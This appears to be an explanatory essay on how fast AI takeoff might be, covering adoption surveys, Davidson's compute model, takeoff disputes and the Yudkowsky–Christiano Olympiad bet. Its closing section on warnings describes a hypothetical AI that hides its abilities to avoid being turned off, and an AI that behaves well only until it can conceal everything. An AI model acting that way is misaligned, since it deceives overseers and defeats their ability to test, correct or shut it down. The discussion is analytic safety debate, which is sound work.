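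Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Just before the change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated the share of firms using AI, weighted by number of employees, at 11% and noted that it had recently fallen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the weighted share at 32% for the months just after the change. The new wording accounts for almost all of that increase.

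Firms don't seem to expect a surge in AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Such expectations have recently been accurate. TechInformed, reporting on a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

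Other surveys find far more users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes one that asks individuals instead of firms. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a working paper based on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses. Those businesses had been through the bank's own training programme, so they are unlikely to be typical.

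| Reported by | Who answered, and when | Share using AI | How much it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Representative US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 57% of users have it in three or fewer business functions |
| Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | 41%, generative AI for work | – |
| @IT | Executives of about 6,000 firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | 89% saw no effect on productivity in three years |
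| The Tribune | 2,473 US small businesses, August 2026 | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it |

The American executives in the four-country survey put the figure at 78%, while the Census Bureau found 18% in the same months. Differences in the questions and in the firms sampled presumably explain most of this gap. The survey results are closer on how much AI is used than on how many users there are. Executives across the four countries used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% of them never used it. *Lab vs. Life* quotes a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

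AI's effects on company earnings look limited so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and companies would struggle to separate a small effect from everything else that influences profits.

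Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. At the upper end, programmers were doing about twice as much coding per release. Some of the additional code may have improved existing products. But even when coding is faster, developers still need time to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it.

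*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds the same contrast more widely, with large gains from generative AI in experiments but modest ones in data on whole labour markets. According to the review, this is likely because firms have to reorganise production and make other investments before they get the full benefit. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. However, the evidence concerns systems that still need a good deal of supervision, and the crucial question is whether more capable ones would spread in the same way.

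### How slow adoption can make takeoff more abrupt

Slow adoption may smooth out AI's economic effects, but it can also make them more abrupt if AGI arrives before weaker systems have had time to spread.

Suppose that AI released at the start of 2028 would raise world output by 80% if every firm used it, and that output otherwise grows by 3% a year. AGI arrives at the start of 2032 and doubles output within a year. If the earlier AI spreads to every firm in four years, output slightly more than doubles before AGI arrives. The takeoff is then slow by Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. If the earlier AI instead spreads evenly over twenty years, only a fifth of its gain is realized by 2032. Output has then risen by only about 31%, so the same AGI produces a fast takeoff.

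In the second case, most of the benefit of the earlier AI had not yet appeared when AGI arrived. Measured output might even fall at first, because firms spend time and money reorganising before they see any return.

The second case requires AGI to avoid the delays that held back its predecessor. If AGI would eventually make output ten times as large, but the gain took twenty years to spread, output would grow by about 12% a year, which is extraordinary by any historical standard but too slow for output to double in a single year. So slow diffusion leads to a gradual economic takeoff if it affects all AI equally, and to a more abrupt one if it affects only the weaker systems.

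AI Futures Project suggests that AGI could avoid some of the delay, because the more general AI is and the more it resembles a human colleague, the less firms have to change to use it. Hospitals needed specialists to install the prediction tools of the 2010s, but a doctor can type a question into a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers, and say firms will still have to evaluate them and fit them into existing work. That seems right for today's agents, but it is less clear for an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does.

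### The case for and against measuring output

Christiano chose world output for his test because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. Output covers everything people pay for, rather than one kind of task as a benchmark does. Governments also publish the figures, so people who disagree about takeoff can bet on them.

In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the proposer of this test, apparently Christiano, raises his probability of a fast takeoff on this measure from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability is on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gives a sudden leap a probability of less than 10%, though the number depends on what counts as a sudden leap.

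He expects the result to depend partly on how well people and AI work together. If they produce more together than they would separately, AI increases output earlier and takeoff is slower. The need to build more computers also slows it. But if half of all AI labour goes into AI research, progress could speed up noticeably when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. He thinks the biggest uncertainty is how much annual revenue AI generates before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would very probably mean a slow takeoff by his test, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the question open.

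Critics of the test object that growth in output may come too late to be useful. They care most about when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out, which could happen years before output speeds up. AI can transform the economy only if it is cheaper than workers in a great many jobs and somebody builds factories and robots. But one very capable system might be enough to gain control of a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret, in which case the economy would hardly benefit from it.

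The test can therefore mislead in either direction. An AGI that costs $10,000 an hour might outmanoeuvre everyone who could have stopped it, but be too expensive to replace many workers. Output might then speed up only gradually, so the takeoff would count as slow although the decisive events were sudden. Or weaker AI might cause years of public alarm and several instructive accidents before factories and regulators caught up. When output then jumped, the takeoff would count as fast despite years of warning.

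Critics also point to European expansion. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't accelerate markedly until the nineteenth century. Somebody who watched only output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. A defender of the test can answer that growth was already unusual by 1700. On one set of estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. That was probably easier to see in hindsight than at the time. The example is good evidence that power can shift before output does, but weaker evidence that output gives no warning, especially for someone watching the leading countries instead of the whole world.

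### When half the basket becomes almost free

Output is also hard to define when some prices collapse. Statisticians have to combine software, haircuts and houses into one number, and the result depends on the weight they give each.

An economy might produce a fixed basket of goods for $100, with $50 going on things AI can make and $50 on everything else. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $5 + $50 = $55, and the resources that used to produce one basket can now produce 100/55, or about 1.8. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $50 and half a cent, and output rises to just under 2 baskets. These are upper limits, reached only if all the workers and machines AI frees can move to whatever is still scarce.

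An improvement a thousand times larger adds only another 10% to output. Neither change would meet Christiano's test, because output never quite doubles. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AGI is not a milestone*, predicting that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth.

The low ceiling comes from holding the mix of goods fixed. Suppose instead that people always spend half their money on what AI makes, so when it becomes ten times cheaper they buy ten times as much of it. An index that gives equal weight to percentage changes in the two halves then rises by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the price falls 10,000-fold, the index rises 100-fold. The same technology produces either a doubling or a hundredfold increase, depending on what people buy and how statisticians count it.

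For very large price falls, the fixed basket is probably more accurate, because few people want 10,000 times as much of anything. People would spend most of their savings on housing, care and other things that AI had not made cheap. Measured growth could then be modest even as the price of scientific research, legal advice or cyberattacks fell almost to nothing, so forecasters would notice the change earlier by watching those prices than by watching growth.

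## How the answers depend on one another

If firms are slow to adopt AI, AI companies earn less and can spend less on the next training run. A forecast about adoption is therefore partly a forecast about capability. The answers to many other questions about takeoff also depend on one another, and two projects have each tried to combine them in a single model. The first, from 2021, mainly maps which answers affect which others. The second, Davidson's 2023 model, assigns a number to each answer and calculates how long takeoff would last.

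### A map of the questions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes one part of a larger model of AI risk. Each node is a claim that people disagree about, and an arrow between two claims means that whether one is true affects how likely the other is. The arrows don't have to represent causes. For example, an early date for AGI makes it more likely that few breakthroughs remain, but doesn't cause it.

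The part about takeoff has four outputs:

- *Intelligence explosion*: whether AI's work on AI eventually makes progress almost vertical over a wide range. This means roughly hyperbolic growth until it meets some limit, a stricter standard than years of progress in months.
- *Jump without self-improvement*: whether capability leaps to human level, or from there to far above it, without any feedback.
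- *Growth of the economy*: how fast output doubles once AGI is a mature technology.
- *Distribution*: whether many comparable systems share the capability, or one or a few projects hold nearly all of it.

Software can drive an explosion only if the difficulty of making improvements grows more slowly than exponentially, there is no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Hardware research is another route to an explosion. Whether there is a jump depends on how much the last increase in computing power, or the last idea, adds, and a hardware overhang can make a jump larger but doesn't cause one.

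The answers about explosions and jumps affect the forecasts for growth and distribution. In an explosion, the economy's doubling times keep shrinking. Otherwise, the writers assume the economy moves to a new, faster exponential rate, which they estimate from the earlier shifts to farming and industry. That comparison alone suggests a doubling every few days or weeks, and they adjust that figure for how hard AI is to improve.

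A jump makes it likely that one project will lead, because some project has to make the jump first. An explosion also makes a single leader more likely, since a leader may pull ahead faster than its rivals can copy it. It also gives the leader a reason to keep its discoveries secret, if using them to improve its own AI is worth more than selling them. But an explosion doesn't guarantee concentration, because all the projects may speed up equally.

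### Four positions in the dispute

The writers use the four outputs to summarise the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and an unnamed sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth of the economy | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years, or more slowly |
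| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson and the sceptic differ on only one of the four rows. Christiano differs from each of them on two rows and from Yudkowsky on three. Yudkowsky differs from both Hanson and the sceptic on all four.

The table has more rows than there are separate disagreements, because some answers follow from others. If Christiano came to expect a jump, he would also have good reason to expect a single leading project and no time for year-long doublings. Most of his answers would then match Yudkowsky's. If he instead stopped expecting an explosion, he would expect growth to settle at a new exponential rate, and his answers would match Hanson's or the sceptic's depending on how fast he thought that rate would be.

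None of the four expects a jump without an explosion, though nothing rules it out. The table covers the positions people had argued for by 2021 and leaves out other coherent ones.

The map also treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single scale, and the writers give an example where this fails. Ten times more computing power might raise a language model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend, but cause a jump in its usefulness, from writing news articles to being able to run companies.

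The published map shows the direction of most links but not their strength. For instance, it gives a reason to expect concentration after a jump, but no estimate of how much more likely a jump makes it.

### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson tried to supply the missing numbers with a model published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for. He assumed that people would reach AGI by scaling up and improving present methods, so he measured the distance to AGI in effective compute.

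**The distance to AGI.** Davidson's median guess, which he regards as highly uncertain, is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. He took this from Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which based its estimates largely on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so AGI would need roughly 300 billion times as much effective compute.

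He estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, though he finds any gap from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and a very speculative extrapolation from this suggests a gap of only about 100 times. Training GPT-3 took 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and if crossing the gap takes two more improvements of that size, the gap is about 100,000 times. The gap may be wide because AI's abilities are uneven. AI might do a fifth of all tasks by exploiting its speed and memory while remaining very bad at others. But a job's tasks are so entangled that automating only some of them is difficult, which is a reason to expect a narrower gap.

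**The speed of crossing it.** The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson assumes that investment surges when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, which he calls "wake-up". Each year after that, companies triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, until the share reaches a cap, while world spending on chips doubles every three years. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of operations per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency (his *r*). On average, effective compute grows a little more than threefold a year, enough to cross a 10,000-fold gap in eight years.

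As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research and grows the economy, which pays for bigger training runs. If AI does a share *x* of a research project's tasks, the project goes at least 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast. With unlimited AI labour and Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, it goes at most 1/(1 − *x*)³ times as fast. At 20% automation the speed-up is between 1.25 and just under 2, at 50% between 2 and 8, and at 75% between 4 and 64.

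| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The simulations vary all the inputs. Their median is lower than the result of the best-guess run, partly because a large gap is impossible if AGI is easy to build, which reduces the median gap to about 2,000. They also allow that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

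Davidson then used his judgement to adjust the results. He lengthened the estimated takeoff by about 30% to account for delays left out of the model, such as gathering data and putting AI to work in laboratories. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to account for jumps that the model can't represent. His 2023 forecast in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assuming AGI by 2100, is about 25% for a takeoff shorter than one year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten.

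These figures are for tasks across the whole economy. For tasks in AI research alone, his probabilities are 10%, 30% and 70%. Takeoff looks slower on this measure because the measured period starts earlier. He expects AI to be able to do a fifth of AI research tasks before it can do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

### How the inputs have fared

Three years of data are enough to check some of these inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, describes how John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's report and Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing power but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about three times. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold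 they expected.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Davidson kept her slow rate to be conservative. He warned that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten takeoff.

Crox found that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch AI's figures. The correction should also shorten takeoff. Effective compute takes about seven years to grow 10,000-fold if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but just under four years if it grows 10.7-fold a year, before counting any extra help from AI. However, companies can't keep raising spending at recent rates forever, and part of the measured progress in algorithms may come from larger scale.

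The new data correct the estimate of how fast AI is advancing, but not of how far it has to go. Nobody has yet been able to test the two inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, the 10³⁶ figure and the 10,000-fold gap. It also means little that 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. In an earlier post about the model, Astral Codex Ten suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps unconsciously, until the date looks sensible. It was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no prevailing opinion for that estimate to match.

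The same post already described Davidson's wake-up date of about 2034 as much too late. It also expressed doubt that wake-up would happen at a single moment, since investors had begun to react and would probably react more strongly later.

Later models change the structure as well as the numbers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts both when powerful AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. Forethought's simulation of the software loop needs no estimate of how much computing power AGI requires, because its main inputs are the initial speed-up, *r*, the distance to the limits of software and the losses from working in parallel.

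### Two ways for the gap to be small

If AGI is only slightly harder to build than AI that can do 20% of tasks, whether AGI is close depends on why the gap in difficulty is small.

Davidson's best guesses are that AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² operations to train and AGI takes 10³⁶, a 10,000-fold gap. If AGI needs only 10³⁴, the gap shrinks to 100-fold, takeoff is shorter and AGI comes sooner. The gap also shrinks to 100-fold if AGI still needs 10³⁶ but the weaker AI needs 10³⁴. Takeoff is again shorter, but AGI comes later because the weaker AI has less time to help develop it. When Davidson varied the model in this second way, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by about three years.

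In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ moves the median date from 2043 to late 2033 and cuts the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Takeoff is shorter partly because the gap is smaller. Also, if AGI is easy, developers reach the gap while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it just by using more chips. In 2023 Davidson thought they could increase that fraction 1,000-fold or more, but that by 2030 there would be room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase.

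A small gap is therefore a good reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it isn't enough to predict an early one.

### Early help makes the approach smoother and shorter

A small calculation in Davidson's summary shows how partial automation speeds up research. Let *x* be the share of the way to full automation that remains. Without help from AI, *x* falls at a constant rate. With help, it falls 1/*x* times as fast, so research moves at twice the human pace when half the way remains and at ten times the human pace when a tenth remains. If the whole distance takes one unit of time without help, the last fraction *f* takes *f* units without help and *f*²/2 with it.

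Setting the unit to 15 years matches his longer estimate for human investment alone:

| Stretch of the way to full automation | Without help from AI | With help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last 80% | 12 years | 4.8 years |
| Last 50% | 7.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Last 10% | 1.5 years | 4 weeks |

The four-week figure is unrealistic, since a single training run can last three months or more, but the calculation shows how early automation can make takeoff both smoother and faster. If AI were no use in research until it could do all of it, research would continue at its human pace for 12 years and then speed up enormously overnight. With early help, the speed-up builds over several years and people can watch it happen, but AGI arrives seven years sooner and the last stages pass quickly.

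Early AI help with research doesn't remove a jump that has another cause. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the jump depends on a single undiscovered insight, researchers with AI assistants will reach it sooner than researchers without them. Suppose finding the insight takes 20 years of work at today's pace, and AI doubles the pace after five years. The insight then arrives after 12½ years. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the jump therefore still needs a view on gradual automation to say when the jump will come.

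The AI Futures Model's lower estimate of early speed-ups has the opposite effect. AGI comes later, but a larger share of the acceleration comes after AI has completely taken over the research.

### Hardware before and after AGI

The amount of hardware at AGI's arrival partly depends on how hard AGI was to train. Davidson's best guess is that one copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second. If a training run of 10³⁶ operations takes four months, the same machines could then run about 10 trillion copies. (Both figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and better ones would reduce the need for physical hardware.)

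If AGI needed only 10²⁸ operations to train and each copy still took as much compute to run, about 100,000 copies could run at once. If a tenth of the machines ran software researchers, there would be 10,000 of them, roughly as many as the people already doing such work. An AGI that took less compute to train would probably also take less to run, so 10,000 may be too low. Still, Davidson gives 10²⁸ as the level below which there might be too few copies to speed up research significantly. An AGI that is very easy to train could therefore come soon, after a short takeoff, and be followed by slower progress than an AGI that took decades to reach.

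Developers can use an overhang before AGI arrives by letting a weaker model think for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI found that having a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that this use of spare hardware brings full automation forward by about five years. Using the hardware early also makes AGI's arrival less abrupt, because much of it is already doing useful work by then.

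A severe chip shortage would weaken two arguments for an abrupt takeoff. It would reduce the overhang, making the leap smaller when AGI arrives, and leave less computing power for experiments, slowing the software loop afterwards. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. If so, a shortage of other equipment would hold back the economy much more than it would hold back hardware research.

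### Changing one answer at a time

The table below starts from Davidson's best guesses and changes one answer in each row. The directions follow from his model, except in the row about a missing part, which his model can't represent.

| Changed answer | Date of AGI | From 20% to 100% of tasks | Progress after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs less computing power | Sooner | Shorter | Perhaps slower, with fewer copies |
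| AI that can do 20% of tasks needs more, AGI the same | Later | Shorter | Little change |
| Software research has lower returns | Later | Longer | Slower |
| AGI needs one missing part | Depends on when someone finds it | Abrupt at the end, total length uncertain | Little direct change |
| Research needs more chips for experiments | Later | Longer | Slower |
| Firms adopt AI more slowly | Somewhat later | Somewhat longer | Little change in research |

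Davidson's forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year depends mostly on the returns to research and on hardware. It would hardly change if the idea of a missing part were refuted, or if there were good evidence that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly.

Human investment drives much of the passage from 20% to 100% of tasks, so the passage could be short even if *r* is below 1 and the software loop therefore can't sustain an acceleration. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about four years. Someone can therefore reject a software-driven intelligence explosion and still expect a fast takeoff by Davidson's measure.

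Slow adoption mainly affects the economic measures of takeoff. If people keep AI under control, Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, about 3% of world output, when it first becomes able to overpower humanity.

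He also tested the inputs by moving each from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the rest fixed. The computing power AGI needs had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap, the losses from working in parallel and the returns to software research. When Astral Codex Ten tried different settings, most moved the dates without removing the sharp acceleration. Making extra researchers almost useless or bottlenecks extremely severe could remove it. According to the post, both required values unlike those economists usually observe, though 100 million AI researchers would be an unusual situation too.

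Changing one input at a time ignores the fact that real evidence often bears on several. Suppose laboratories find it surprisingly hard to fit AI into their work. Going from 20% to 100% would probably take longer, but early AI would also help less with research, so AGI would come later. Davidson's finding that a slower takeoff brings AGI forward wouldn't apply, because it assumes that nothing else changes. His simulations include some of these connections. In them, for example, a large gap is more likely when AGI is hard to build, and investment in one area of AI tends to grow quickly when investment in the others does. He suspects that he made the connections too strong, which would exaggerate the chances of both very short and very long takeoffs.

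## Why the dispute keeps being taken apart

Two people who use Davidson's model can compare their inputs to find where they differ. Most arguments about takeoff come without a list of inputs, so people have to find their disagreement by talking. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent two hours in a chat room looking for something that one of them expected in the next few years and the other didn't. They stopped without agreeing on a bet.

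### Two hours in search of a bet

Christiano wanted a bet because he and Yudkowsky each thought recent history supported his own view. Yudkowsky had just written that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 kept surprising people who believed in smooth progress. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's views, to the extent they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong about those years, but said this was only because events had turned out even less like Hanson's picture than he had expected.

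Christiano first tried to specify a rate of progress. He said that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. Research might double in speed again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if an AI helped design a chip and researchers using the chip then finished a paper in one month instead of two, or if every part of research sped up except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, with whatever bottlenecks remained.

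Yudkowsky didn't see how anyone could measure that. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a given task requires as methods improve. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. Most later estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are based on a similar measure of software efficiency, so they give anyone who shares Yudkowsky's doubt little reason to change their mind.

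Yudkowsky was more interested in where the AI that ends the world would come from. He thought it could be an odd prototype at the edge of the industry, with no predecessor that had 90% of the technology and earned a trillion dollars. Christiano answered that earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same thing. He argued that if one machine could improve itself beyond anyone's control in a day, a machine from several years earlier would already have done so in a month.

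This seemed to offer a test. Christiano reasoned that if such a machine can appear suddenly, products that earn $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that regulators and slow-moving firms can hold back a product but not an AI powerful enough to ignore them. He said the company that ends the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators would approve the car a few years too late. Christiano's best general measure of whether an AI system mattered had been its income, but income couldn't distinguish the two views if Yudkowsky didn't expect early systems to earn much.

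They also considered Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He might bet against Christiano's forecast, on "literally anything else but that". Christiano expected to be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex failed, so Christiano wanted to bet only on large jumps in value. He also forecast that Nvidia would do worse than other companies with a stake in AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so a bet on Nvidia's shares wouldn't test their disagreement either.

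Economic growth was the most promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look much more like Christiano's view coming true. But if growth stayed ordinary, Yudkowsky wouldn't win the bet until the world ended.

A forecast that nothing unusual will happen until a sudden catastrophe may be true, even though nobody can confirm it beforehand. But ordinary years are no evidence for it, since they fit most other forecasts too. Christiano could fairly object to Yudkowsky claiming credit for past surprises without saying in advance what would surprise him.

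### The Olympiad bet

Two months later they found a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems and about 8% win gold. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could reach gold-medal level under the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

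Even after all their discussion, Yudkowsky attributed forecasts to Christiano that Christiano didn't hold. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky lists things he had thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including good programmers earning $10 million a year and companies spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers, and expected no such training run until people had already faced the dangers of powerful AI.

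Christiano calculated how much the bet's result should change someone's trust in each man, taking his own probability as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, so the same person should trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky. Some readers thought the twofold change was far too large for a forecast to which neither man had given much time, and Christiano largely agreed.

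In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model had the same time as the students, no internet access and no tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, according to the news site IT-Online. A reader's comment under Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question then resolved to "yes", with Christiano confirming the result, which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

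The terms had still caused some confusion. Both men had mentioned the end of 2025 in the original exchange, but the final version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano asked people to use the final version on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. If the first gold-level system had appeared in October 2025, the two sides could have disagreed about who won.

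Christiano wrote in advance that the result would be weak evidence about his main reasons for expecting smooth progress. Those reasons apply to crowded fields with a lot of money at stake, but few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and the field had hardly any trend to extrapolate. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods, so a gold medal wouldn't show which of them understood intelligence better.

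Even so, he said that a loss might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These changes multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2. They are large given how few of his reasons he thought the evidence affected, but he also saw an early gold as a sign that concentrated engineering could produce big results without a long period of smooth progress.

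The details of the result favour Christiano more than the headline does. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42 by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano had separately given a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth, and neither system solved it in 2025.

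DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability, because an earlier version of DeepMind's model had solved a "medium-hard" problem from the American olympiad by May 2025. Somebody who updated their forecast every few months would have been much less surprised in July 2025 than somebody who had last updated in 2021. The bet showed that Christiano's four-year forecast was too low, but not whether the trend had broken or had been steeper than he thought all along.

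### Warnings and safety tests

People also argue about takeoff for different practical reasons. Some want to know whether there will be warning signs before a disaster. Others want to know whether safety methods that work on weak AI will still work on strong AI, or whether one company or country will get far ahead of the rest. The speed of takeoff is relevant to all of these questions but doesn't settle any of them.

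Weaker systems can serve as a warning only if people notice the danger and then act, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he compares AI with Covid-19, a fairly smooth and locally predictable crisis that everyone could see. Governments were alarmed, he says, but rich countries didn't hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. We can't tell from one pandemic how governments would respond to AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that a visible problem will get the response its discoverers want.

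An AI might also hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of killing everyone. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year, because people might turn it off if they knew how close it was. Observers would see slower progress than expected and then a sudden leap, even though the AI's real ability grew smoothly. Whether people get a warning therefore depends on how well developers can measure what a system could do if it tried, as well as on how fast its abilities grow.

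Barnett argues that gradual progress lets people handle problems as they arise. In *Continuity Assumptions*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applies this argument to deception. He suggests that developers who keep testing a model during training could stop training it while it is still bad at deceiving them.

Yudkowsky objects that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability changes gradually. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing expects its operators to catch it, so it has a reason to behave well. Once it can hide everything, that reason is gone. He fears that operators will see a weaker system avoiding forbidden actions and conclude that their methods work. If he is right, a slower takeoff would allow many more tests, but they would keep producing the same misleading result.

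Barnett's argument is most convincing for faults that appear whether or not the AI can get away with them, such as a model that misunderstands instructions or cheats clumsily. It is weaker for faults that appear only when an AI expects to succeed. Even for the first kind, developers need enough time between the first sign and the danger. If a fault would become visible a year before it became dangerous at today's pace of progress, developers would have about five weeks to fix it at ten times that pace.

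### What a four-month lead is worth

Many people associate a gradual takeoff with many comparable competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, has argued that a soft takeoff can still give one project a decisive advantage. A calculation shows how this could happen without any jump.

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and each company's research becomes ten times as fast as today when its AI reaches a certain level. The rival reaches that level four months after the leader. The table measures progress beyond that level, in months of research at today's pace.

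| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The rival is always four months behind by the calendar, but after four months the gap has grown from four months of progress at today's pace to 40 months, or more than three years. A more gradual acceleration would give the same result if both companies went through it four months apart and eventually worked at ten times today's pace for long enough.

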